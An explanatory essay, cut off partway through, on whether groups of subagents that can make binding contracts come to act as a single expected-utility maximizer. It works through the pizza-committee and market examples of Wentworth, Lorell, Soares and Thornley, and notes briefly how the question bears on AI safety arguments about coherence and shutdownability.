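# Do subagents that can make contracts end up acting as one expected-utility maximizer?

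## Subagents, unranked options and what it means to act as one agent

In decision theory, a subagent has its own preferences but is part of a larger system. Committee members and traders in a market are subagents, and some theories of the mind describe a person as a set of drives competing for control. A group of subagents may behave like one agent with one consistent set of goals, but if it doesn't, it can miss deals that every member would have welcomed. One side of a current debate holds that subagents able to make binding contracts will close all those deals, and that the group will then act as a single agent. The other side doubts that the contracts are needed, or that real subagents would manage to conclude them. AI safety researchers care about the answer because part of the case for worrying about advanced AI depends on the premise that a capable system will act like a single agent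 of this kind.

### Utility and the four axioms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. If the agent only chooses between outcomes that are certain, any numbers in the right order will do. The order isn't enough for risky choices, because the agent has to weigh a good chance of something decent against a small chance of something excellent.

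The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how to get the extra information. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She considers a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff rises until she is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. This equals the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability (1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1).

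The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. A scale running from 1 to 5, with Bangkok at 4, describes the same traveller equally well. So two people's utilities have no common unit, and their choices don't reveal whether one loves Cardiff while the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives. Anyone who proposes to add up the utilities of several subagents has to justify a rate for converting between their scales.

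John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which preferences fit this picture. They imposed four axioms on preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
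- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third thing.

An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximizer, whether or not it ever calculates expected utilities.

For groups, completeness and independence are the two axioms that matter. The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation of independence in 1953. In a version with a hundred tickets, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many take the certain money. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many of the same people switch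 to the larger prize. Only a part common to both options has changed, so the switch violates independence, and no utility function fits both choices.

Completeness is open to a different doubt, because a rational person may be unable to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people live to sixty. If a "preference" is whatever she chooses, completeness holds automatically, because she always chooses something. But if it is a judgment about which option is better, she may not have one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill in the gaps in her preferences without violating the other requirements. Filling them in is called completion.

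### A gap is not a tie

In both a preference gap and a tie, the agent prefers neither option. The standard way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly and check whether the agent then prefers it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates the test with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Someone can have a successful career as a lawyer (A) or as a clarinettist (B), and neither seems better to her. A+ is the same legal career with a slightly higher salary, and she clearly prefers it to A. If A and B were tied, she would also have to prefer A+ to B. But often the higher salary leaves her as undecided as before. In that case A and B were not tied, and she has a gap between them.

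Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines two options as tied when the agent likes each at least as much as the other, and as having a gap between them when it likes neither at least as much as the other. Gustafsson points out that these definitions alone would make no practical difference, because an expected-utility maximizer whose ties were all relabeled as gaps would be no easier to exploit. The difference appears only when the options change slightly, so he stipulates that a gap must survive at least some small worsening of one option. If even the slightest worsening would make the agent prefer the other option, he treats the two as tied.

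Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement test detects. Some think the chooser lacks information, and others think "better" is a vague word with borderline cases. Ruth Chang argues for a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. These disputes concern a single mind making a judgment. A group's preferences can have a gap simply because two members want different things and each has a veto.

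### The committee with vetoes

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) builds on exactly this. Two people share a pizza. One wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms; the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. They change their order only if neither objects. With some illustrative utilities, and a fifth option that Wentworth's example lacks, their situation looks like this:

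| Pizza | Pepperoni-lover | Mushroom-lover |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 10 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 10 |
| Both toppings | 10 | 10 |
| Pepperoni and a free drink | 11 | 1 |

The committee will switch from cheese to anything else, but it won't switch between pepperoni and mushroom in either direction. To an outside observer, it seems to prefer whichever of those two it already has.

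Even so, nobody can drain the committee's resources by exploiting it. The classic way to exploit an agent is a money pump, and Gustafsson opens with an example set in 1955. A new hire prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate one. A dean who knows this charges him $20 for each swap. After three swaps, he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer. The veto committee accepts a swap only if it leaves every member at least as well off, so no chain of accepted swaps can leave any member worse off than at the start.

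The veto protects the group. If three members rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B and decide by majority instead, they will vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A, and the dean can exploit them again.

No single utility function describes the committee. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) gives a short proof that covers the general case. Suppose the group prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. A utility function would have to give C the same number as both A and B, yet give B a higher number than A, which is impossible. In the table, A is pepperoni, B is pepperoni with the drink, and C is mushroom. This is the small-improvement test applied to a group.

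The fifth row is necessary because Wentworth's original four pizzas contain no such trio. The utilities 0, 1, 1 and 2 reproduce every strict preference the committee has over those four, so one could describe the committee as a utility maximizer that finds pepperoni and mushroom equally good and doesn't bother to switch. Ruling out that description requires a sweetened option.

Conversely, for any ranking of finitely many options that has gaps but no cycles, there is a committee whose unanimous decisions reproduce it. The number of members it needs is the ranking's order dimension, which is the smallest number of complete rankings such that one option beats another exactly when it ranks higher in all of them. A ranking without gaps has order dimension 1, so one member is enough. The pizza table has order dimension 2. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

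This result is about behaviour, so a person whose choices have order dimension 2 need not have two subagents inside her, just as an expected-utility maximizer need not calculate expected utilities. Wentworth went further and hypothesized that human minds are closer to negotiating committees than to single optimizers.

His other main example was the financial market, the standard case of a system that leaves no easy money for outsiders to extract. What a market will accept depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, which depends in turn on the market's history. Nate Soares (2023), in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, works through a case with two traders and two goods. Alice's utility is log(peppers) + ½ log(mushrooms), with logarithms to base 10, and Bob's has the ½ on peppers instead. The price is three peppers to a mushroom. At that price Alice is content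 with six peppers for every mushroom, and Bob with one and a half. (Soares's post inverts a derivative and swaps the two ratios; the holdings that follow use the corrected ones.)

Someone offers the market 60 peppers for 10 mushrooms, all or nothing. If Alice owns nearly everything, say 120 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the deal would raise her utility from 2.73 to 2.76, and the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, say 30 peppers and 20 mushrooms, the deal would lower his utility from 2.04 to 1.98, and the market refuses. The price is the same in both cases. Economists say that such a market has no representative agent, meaning that no single trader's utility function predicts what the market will do.

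### Safe from exploitation, but missing sure gains

Soares objects that the market's preferences should be defined over outcomes that specify who gets what, since a market may well treat "Alice gains peppers" and "Bob gains peppers" differently. Wentworth replies in the dialogue that even these preferences have gaps. In one trade, Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms. In another, Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would have left Alice 2 peppers up and Bob no worse off.

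The pizza committee has the same problem. Suppose it has pepperoni and can swap it for mushroom, then swap the mushroom for pepperoni with a drink. The pepperoni-lover vetoes the first swap because it would take her from 10 to 0. Even if that swap went through, the mushroom-lover would veto the second, which would take him from 10 to 1. So they stay at 10 and 0, when making both swaps would have given them 11 and 1. They have followed a dominated strategy, meaning a plan that leads to something worse, by their own preferences, than another plan open to them.

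Economists describe such missed gains with the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no member can gain without another losing. In the pizza table, pepperoni with the drink (11, 1) and both toppings (10, 10) are on the frontier. The other three options are not, because each has an alternative that would help at least one member and hurt nobody. The frontier doesn't determine which of its points the group should choose, and the members' interests conflict over that choice.

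So "efficient" can have two meanings that are easy to confuse. A group is unexploitable if no sequence of trades can drain it. A group takes every sure gain if it never settles for an outcome when another available outcome is at least as good for every member and better for some. The veto committee is unexploitable but misses sure gains. In the dialogue, Soares admits that he sometimes used "you can't pump money out of it" as shorthand for both.

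He denies, though, that capable subagents would pass up these gains. Alice and Bob would accept both trades, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper as a side payment (a transfer in return for agreement), leaving each of them one pepper ahead. Even without side payments, they could agree in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the other way round. The loser would want to veto the result once the coin had landed, but before the toss, a mutual promise to accept either result is worth an average of $499,999.50 to each of them.

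Wentworth raises two difficulties. First, utilities have no common unit, so "do whatever raises the total" is not yet a usable instruction. Soares agrees, and says the members also need something else, such as a shared idea of a fair split. Second, many real systems can't make side deals, even when those deals would be rational. The pancreas and the thalamus, for example, can't arrange to trade energy. Soares agrees that this describes today's systems, but expects an AI powerful enough to matter to take any gains that leave none of its members worse off.

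The other questions depend on whether the power to make contracts turns an unexploitable group into one that takes every sure gain. Wentworth came to think it does, and in 2023 he and Lorell withdrew his earlier claim because of an example in which two pizza-eaters make a contract. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem forces an agent to choose between maximizing expected utility and following dominated strategies. Even if contracts did complete the group's ranking of outcomes, the ranking would cover only outcomes that are certain. *Why Subagents?* left out uncertainty. To count as an expected-utility maximizer, the group would also have to rank lotteries in a way that respects independence.

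## How a contract can fill in missing preferences

In Soares's dialogue with Wentworth, Alice and Bob would each end up with one more pepper if they accepted both trades and Alice then made her side payment. But after the first trade, Bob has two mushrooms and would like to veto the second trade, which would take them away. If the trades come in the other order, Alice is the one who would rather stop halfway. To be sure of the gain, they need a contract that binds their later choices, so that each gives up a veto he or she may later want to use.

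Wentworth's original model of markets let traders exchange goods but not promises. *Why Not Subagents?* adds promises and argues that they make the group's preferences complete. Wentworth and Lorell returned to the question because Thornley had proposed using preference gaps to build AI systems that let people shut them down. That plan may fail if agents tend to close their own gaps.

### Trading one veto for another

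Wentworth and Lorell imagine themselves, as John and David, sharing a pizza. Their utilities are:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Sometimes someone offers to replace the pizza they have with another kind. They accept only if both prefer the new one.

John and David both rank pepperoni above mushroom. David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either, so the group has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or between anchovy and pepperoni. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap because it would lower his utility from 2 to 1. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it because his utility would fall from 3 to 2.

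In the contract, John and David each give up a veto in return for the other doing the same. John promises to allow a trade of mushroom for anchovy, and David promises to allow a trade of anchovy for pepperoni. The group now ranks all five pizzas, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both should sign depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose they will get just one offer. Half the time they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and half the time they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. If they keep their vetoes, they stay with what they have, and on average David gets 2 and John gets 1.5. If they give up their vetoes, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

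Only one of them gains in each situation. When they start with mushroom, David gains 2 and John loses 1. When they start with anchovy, John gains 2 and David loses 1. The contract is attractive to both only before they know which situation they will be in, so they have to sign it before they find out and then stick to it.

### Why the contract needs a lottery

An even split of offers is a favorable case. Suppose instead that John and David will have mushroom with probability 1/4 (and get an offer of anchovy) or anchovy with probability 3/4 (and get an offer of pepperoni). David's promise will now leave him worse off three times as often as John's promise benefits him.

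| Agreement | Ends with mushroom | Ends with anchovy | Ends with pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John drops his, David drops his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

David would refuse the plain exchange, which takes him from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide some of the terms. Right after both sign, they draw a random number that determines whether David loses his veto. If the probability that he loses it is 1/3, each of them gains a quarter of a point on average.

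The 1/3 keeps the total chance of anchovy the same. John's promise turns all the mushroom cases into anchovy, which adds 1/4. David's promise turns a third of the anchovy cases into pepperoni, which removes 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. So the contract replaces a 1/4 chance of mushroom with a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

Choosing the probability this way avoids the problem that utilities have no common unit. Nobody has to compare how much David loves anchovy with how much John dislikes it. Any other utilities that gave the same rankings would work, because the only net change is from a pizza that both rank lower to one that both rank higher. The lottery serves the same purpose as the side payment in the pepper market. John and David adjust the odds because they have no spare peppers to hand over.

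Both would also accept contracts other than the balanced one. If David drops his veto with probability p and John drops his for certain, David expects 3 − 0.75p and John expects 1 + 1.5p. Both do better than before at any p between 1/6 and 2/3. David would like p near the bottom of that range and John would like it near the top, so they still disagree about which contract to choose.

They also have a reason to cheat. If John keeps his promise but David keeps his veto, David expects 3 instead of 2.75. If David keeps his promise but John keeps his veto, John expects 1.75 instead of 1.5. Each does better by keeping his veto whatever the other does, but if both do so, they are back at 2.5 for David and 1.25 for John. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the argument needs a contract and not just an exchange of promises.

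### Strong incompleteness

The general argument starts from the same pattern of preferences that rules out a utility function, in which the group prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. Wentworth and Lorell call this strong incompleteness. In the pizza example, A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy.

They claim that whenever a group's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract shifts probability from a worse state to a better one. The contract adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. The group ends up with C more often as the first probability rises and less often as the second rises. One can find the right pair by setting both to 1 and checking how often the group ends up with C.

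If C is less frequent than before the contract, we can keep the first probability at 1 and lower the second. When the second reaches 0, the group trades A for C but never C for B, so C is more frequent than it was originally. The frequency changes continuously as the second probability falls, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal its original value somewhere in between. If C is instead more frequent than before the contract, the same method works with the two probabilities swapped. In the pizza example, dropping both vetoes cuts the frequency of anchovy from 3/4 to 1/4. Fully restoring David's veto raises it to 1, and it equals 3/4 when he drops the veto with probability 1/3.

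The second half of the argument concerns groups without strong incompleteness. Such a group may still have unranked pairs, but Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function can treat those pairs as ties. They sort the states into sets so that the group has no preference within any set and at least one preference between any two sets. Suppose the group prefers some state s in one set to some state t in another, and let u be another member of t's set. If s and u were unranked, then s, t and u would form a strongly incomplete trio, which the assumption rules out. If the group preferred u to s, it would also prefer u to t, which is impossible because u and t are in the same set. So the group must prefer s to u. Repeating this step shows that it prefers everything in the first set to everything in the second. Numbering the sets from worst to best gives the utility function.

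The random contract for the pizzas fits this result whichever way the draw goes. With probability 1/3, David loses his veto and the group has the full ranking of all five pizzas. With probability 2/3, he keeps it and the group still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But the group now ranks both above mushroom, so the missing preference is harmless for these five pizzas, and a utility function can give anchovy and pepperoni the same number.

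Wentworth and Lorell conclude that when members can make contracts, a group's preferences are stable only if they are not strongly incomplete. Strong incompleteness gives the group an incentive to change, because some contract is available that every member would welcome. Without it, the group has no such incentive and already behaves like a utility maximizer.

Wentworth and Lorell apply this argument to financial markets as a challenge to economists, most of whom say that real markets have no representative agent. If they are right, the argument implies that traders are missing gains, and a third party could arrange the contracts and charge for the service. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to ordinary people, and marketing them. The absence of a representative agent could therefore mean that there is unclaimed profit, or that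 the contracts cost more to arrange than they are worth. The argument doesn't establish which explanation is correct.

### The ranking covers pizzas, not gambles

The utility function at the end of this argument only ranks the pizzas. It could assign them the numbers 1 to 5, from cheese up to sausage, or equally well 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100.

The two sets of numbers predict different choices between gambles. Suppose someone offers to replace an anchovy pizza with a coin toss between sausage and cheese. Under the first set, the coin toss averages 3, the same as anchovy. Under the second, it averages 50.5, so the group should readily accept the offer. The pizza contract doesn't determine which set is right.

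Offering the group a lottery creates a new missing preference, even though its ranking of pizzas is complete. The coin toss is worth 2 to both David and John, but anchovy is worth 3 to David and only 1 to John, so David prefers anchovy and John prefers the coin toss.

Wentworth and Lorell's argument doesn't directly apply if each lottery is treated as another state, because it assumes a finite number of states and there are infinitely many lotteries. Even a complete ranking of all lotteries could violate independence, as the choices in Allais's example do. The group would maximize expected utility if it always maximized the same weighted sum of David's and John's utilities, but showing that it does so takes a separate argument.

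### Gains that one contract leaves behind

The argument shows that a strongly incomplete group can always find some improvement if the relevant offers have a chance of coming up, but it doesn't show that one contract will capture every gain.

Adding an option can bring the problem back. Suppose the draw has left David with his veto, so anchovy and pepperoni count as tied. Now a pizzeria introduces pepperoni with a free drink, worth 2.5 to David and 3.5 to John. Both prefer it to plain pepperoni, but David still prefers anchovy to either pepperoni option, and John still prefers either one to anchovy. The group is strongly incomplete again and needs another contract. So whether a gap is harmless depends on which other options are available, and when many options differ only slightly, few gaps are harmless.

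The other difficulty is that members choose the probabilities to suit the offers they expect on average. Suppose the group has a mushroom pizza. Someone offers anchovy for it, and then someone else offers pepperoni, but only in exchange for anchovy. With the old vetoes, the group would keep the mushroom, worth 1 to David and 2 to John. Accepting both offers would give them pepperoni, worth 2 to David and 3 to John. But under the contract with David's probability at 1/3, the group always takes the anchovy and goes on to pepperoni only one time in three. David's expected value is about 2.67 and John's is about 1.67, less than the 2 John would have had without a contract. John agreed to the terms because they were good for him on average across the situations he might face, though not in this one. A more detailed contract could have made David give up his veto whenever the anchovy had replaced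 a mushroom pizza.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they haven't established which completion a group will choose when its preferences have many gaps, but they argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on this. If a contract leaves some chance of strongly incomplete preferences, the members can improve the contract, so one that nobody can improve leaves no such chance. This requires that the members can write any contract they like and that negotiations don't break down.

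### Choices that nobody can undo

Using anchovy this way also requires that the group be able to switch to it and then from it to another topping. If nobody ever offered anchovy to a group with mushroom, John's promise would be worth nothing to David, and David would have no reason to make a promise in return. The group's preferences would remain strongly incomplete, but the group wouldn't miss out on any gain.

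Irreversible choices produce this situation. Suppose John and David are stranded on an island, and a lifeboat with one free seat will take one of them while the other dies. The possible outcomes are that John survives with an injury, John survives unharmed, or David survives. Both men would rather John survive unharmed than injured, but each prefers his own survival to the other's, whether or not John is injured. This is strong incompleteness, with David's survival in the place of anchovy. The usual contract would have John give up his life for David's, and David later give up his life to restore John, this time uninjured. The second exchange is impossible, so John would die and get nothing in return.

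Since nobody can offer to bring John back, the group will never make a choice that contradicts a ranking with David's survival at the bottom. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that the group still acts like a utility maximizer. But this makes the conclusion much weaker, because an observer filled in the missing preference and the members had no incentive to fill it in themselves.

Irreversibility doesn't rule out every contract, but whether the two have reason to sign one depends on what would happen without it. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0 to each of them. If each would veto the other's rescue and the boat would leave empty, both would get 0. Agreeing to toss a coin for the seat would give each an expected 0.5, so both would sign before the boat arrived. But if they expect the seat to go to whoever is nearest, with even odds, each already has an expected 0.5 and gains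 nothing from the coin toss.

### Values that change while the group is trading

So far, the value of a pizza has been the pleasure of eating it. Wentworth and Lorell point out that when offers are for particular exchanges, a pizza is also valuable for what it might be traded for. They imagine a town full of vegetarians who would happily give up sausage for mushroom. Both men might then trade a pizza they like better for mushroom, so that they could exchange the mushroom for sausage.

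An example shows how much this can upset a contract. Let r be the chance of meeting such a vegetarian before dinner, and suppose that nobody wants pepperoni, so whoever has it eats it. Mushroom is then worth 1 + 3r to David and 2 + 2r to John. If r is 0.8, the values are 3.4 and 3.6, and both prefer mushroom to pepperoni. If r is 0.4, David values mushroom at 2.2 and prefers it to pepperoni, while John values it at 2.8 and doesn't. If r is 0.2, the values are 1.6 and 2.4, and both prefer pepperoni. As the evening goes on and the chance falls, their shared preference for mushroom becomes a gap and then a shared preference for pepperoni. News about the number of vegetarians in town could have the same effect.

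Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the contract would probably have to commit the members to a policy (a plan for what to do as time passes and information comes in) rather than a fixed ranking. They also note that moving probability from mushroom to pepperoni can affect the group later, because the two pizzas lead to different further trades. They expect these effects to benefit everyone if the members count future prospects when valuing each pizza, but they don't prove it. They assume that the members agree about how likely each offer is. If the members disagree, there may be no probability that suits both, though they might be able to bet with each other instead.

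Their most serious caveat is that, in the pizza model, John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell call this "inconsistent myopia" and admit it is odd. They suggest it makes sense when something else does the planning, such as a designer who chooses a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance, or evolution or a machine-learning process that shapes them. Otherwise, they would let John and David look ahead throughout and value each pizza for the future trades it allows as well as the pleasure of eating it.

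But subagents that plan ahead throughout may not need the contract. Thornley argues that an agent with preference gaps can avoid dominated strategies by planning its trades as a sequence. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which presents theorems about such agents, rejects Wentworth and Lorell's claim that these gaps lead to dominated strategies.

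## Whether foresight can replace the contract

John and David keep a mushroom pizza, though they could have traded it for anchovy and then traded the anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell attribute this to gaps in the group's preferences. Thornley thinks the veto is responsible, because John turns down the anchovy without considering what he could trade it for. Thornley argues that an agent with the same gaps could get the pepperoni by thinking two trades ahead, without filling them in.

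### What the theorems prove

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley reviewed the results that AI safety researchers had cited for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects expected utility with the four axioms and doesn't involve dominated strategies. The later theorems of Leonard Savage and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey don't involve them either. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences.

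The complete class theorem comes closest. It states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it can't show that they must be complete.

That leaves money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses and so aren't theorems. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If his money pump for completeness fails, the others don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

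In the pump for completeness, which Ruth Chang suggested and Gustafsson discusses, an agent with the committee's gaps starts with a pepperoni pizza. It can swap the pepperoni for anchovy, and then the anchovy for mushroom. It has no preference about either swap, so it may well make both and end up with mushroom when it could have kept pepperoni. Philosophers call such a pump non-forcing because the agent's preferences permit the bad plan at every step but never require it.

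### The Caprice Rule

A veto committee is safe from that pump, since John would refuse to give up pepperoni for anchovy. It has trouble when the same trades run upwards, from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni. Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule, which handles both directions. He named it after a similar rule by the philosopher Brian Weatherson for agents with several probability functions.

An agent following the rule compares whole sequences of trades by their final outcomes. It rejects a sequence if another available one has an outcome that ranks at least as high on all of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. It may choose any of the remaining sequences. Here is the upward case for a single agent whose two utility functions are David's and John's. In the notation of the debate, mushroom is A, anchovy is B and pepperoni is A+.

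| Sequence | Result | First utility function | Second utility function | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the first trade | A | 1 | 2 | No: A+ is higher on both |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | B | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Accept both | A+ | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The agent always accepts the first trade and can then stop or go on. It never ends up with mushroom, and it still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

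When the trades run downwards, the agent may keep the pepperoni or swap it for anchovy and stop. Stopping at anchovy takes memory as well as foresight. The agent has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, and it refuses the mushroom only because it remembers giving up pepperoni. Thornley states this as a policy that the agent will not choose any option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

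An agent that looks ahead can follow the policy without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose it turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. It likes Y less than X, so the policy leaves only Z. Choosing Z would go against its preferences if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would like Z less than X too. Both remaining options would be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have taken X earlier. The proof assumes that the agent knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from its later choices. Thornley thinks he is entitled to both assumptions, because an agent that loses out for lack of knowledge or reasoning ability needn't have anything wrong with its preferences.

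### Agents that cannot see what is coming

The traders in Wentworth and Lorell's model don't look ahead. Thornley replies that if an agent can see the route to pepperoni, it will get there by following the Caprice Rule. He argues that if it can't, it doesn't know it has missed anything, and it has no more reason to change its preferences than someone who didn't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

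Thornley grants Wentworth and Lorell's point that a designer or a training process could complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. But he points out that coherence arguments were supposed to show that advanced agents would do this themselves, whatever their designers wanted. A designer who wants an agent with incomplete preferences can leave them incomplete.

He also doubts that completion always helps a short-sighted agent. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, the agent can get A+ only by first choosing B over A. In the other, it can get B+ only by first choosing A over B. If it chooses A with probability p in both, it misses a gain with probability 1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − p), which is 1/2 whatever p is. So a designer who commits the agent to always choosing A, or always choosing B, doesn't change its chance of missing a gain.

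It matters here whether the agent picks at random or keeps what it has under a veto rule, although Thornley says it doesn't. A veto committee that starts with A in one situation and B in the other keeps its starting option and misses the gain both times. If the designer gives it the ranking A+ over B over A, it reaches A+ in the first situation and still has B in the second. Under the veto rule, completion is therefore a clear improvement, as Wentworth and Lorell claim.

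Wentworth replied that short-sightedness wasn't his main objection. Even an agent that plans ahead may not know which trades it will be able to make. When someone offers John and David anchovy, they can't be sure anyone will offer pepperoni later. He suspects that small decision trees, with every branch known in advance, make the Caprice Rule look better than it would in a realistic environment.

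Thornley treats the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose the agent has a 1/2 chance of being able to swap B for A+ later, and would do so with probability p if it could. Taking B now is then a gamble that yields A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. If the agent prefers either A or this gamble to the other, it takes the one it prefers. If it has no preference, Thornley says, neither choice is dominated. This method works for decision trees of any size, but it makes the agent's preferences over gambles matter as much as its preferences over pizzas.

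### Gambles between unranked outcomes

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* objected that keeping A should count as dominated. If the agent instead takes B and always accepts A+ when it can, it will have A+ instead of A half the time. The other half it will have B, which is no worse than A.

Thornley replied with an example in which an agent compares careers that differ in love and money. The agent isn't sure whether to give love a weight of 0.4 and money 0.6, or the other way round. It prefers one career to another only if that career scores higher under both weightings.

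| Option | Love | Money | Score if love counts 0.4 | Score if love counts 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| A+ | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10% chance of A+, otherwise B | 9 | 1.1 | 4.26 | 5.84 |

The last row shows the gamble for an agent that would accept A+ one time in five. (Thornley's comment gives its money score as 0.11, an error that doesn't affect the result.) A scores higher than the gamble on one weighting and lower on the other, so the agent has no preference between them. Even if the agent would always accept A+, the gamble would score 5.3 and 5.2, and the agent would still have no preference. An agent that keeps A gives up a lot of love for a lot of money, which isn't obviously a mistake.

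Thornley distinguishes statewise dominance from the commenter's relation, which he calls pseudodominance. One gamble statewise dominates another if the agent likes its outcome at least as much in every state of the world, and more in at least one. Pseudodominance is the same except that the outcomes may be unranked in some states. Thornley expects capable agents to prefer a gamble that statewise dominates, but not always one that pseudodominates, because always doing so would give them cyclic preferences.

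The commenter suspected that Thornley's own example of a cycle matched outcomes to states differently in each comparison. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with three equally likely states that stay fixed throughout:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

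G1 pseudodominates G2 because G1 has A+ in the state where G2 has A, and their outcomes in the other two states are unranked. In the same way, G2 pseudodominates G3, and G3 pseudodominates G1. An agent that acted on this relation could be exploited in the same way as the new hire who paid the dean for three swaps.

All three gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds, and Francis and Gustafsson think only the odds should matter. They defend a principle called Stochastic Dominance. Roughly, an agent must prefer one gamble to another if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level.

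The hard cases for this principle are called opaque sweetening. For example, someone might have no preference between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, even if either salary were a dollar higher. She can flip a coin and become a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails, or she can reverse the two and get an extra dollar either way. However the coin lands, she won't prefer the career the second gamble gives her, even with the dollar, to the one the first would have given her. But the second gamble offers the same careers at the same odds, plus a dollar.

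Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to prefer the extra dollar. She cares about fulfilment and pay. What she gains in fulfilment on heads, she loses on tails, and the same goes for the basic salaries, so only the dollar is left over. The opposing argument is that she may defer to her better-informed self, who will know how the coin landed and will have no preference. They reply that deference of this kind isn't always sensible. If one gamble pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays A on heads and A+ on tails, she knows that she won't be indifferent between them after the toss. She should still be indifferent before it. (They leave open whether gaps are rational in the first place.)

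The pizza contract is a case of opaque sweetening, so this dispute applies to it. When the two offers are equally likely, the contract gives John and David either anchovy instead of mushroom or pepperoni instead of anchovy, and the group's original preferences don't rank either pair. The contract improves only the odds, replacing a 1/2 chance of mushroom with a 1/2 chance of pepperoni and leaving the chance of anchovy at 1/2. Someone who rejects Stochastic Dominance could therefore deny that a single agent with these preference gaps has any reason to want what the contract provides.

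If Francis and Gustafsson are right, the agent should want it. But the agent can get it without completing its preferences. Before it knows which pizza it will have, it decides to accept either offer. When the offer comes, it has no preference about accepting, so it has no reason to depart from the plan.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen turned the case for foresight into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He assumes only that preferences contain no cycle in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them to the next. This condition, called Suzumura consistency, doesn't require preferences to be transitive.

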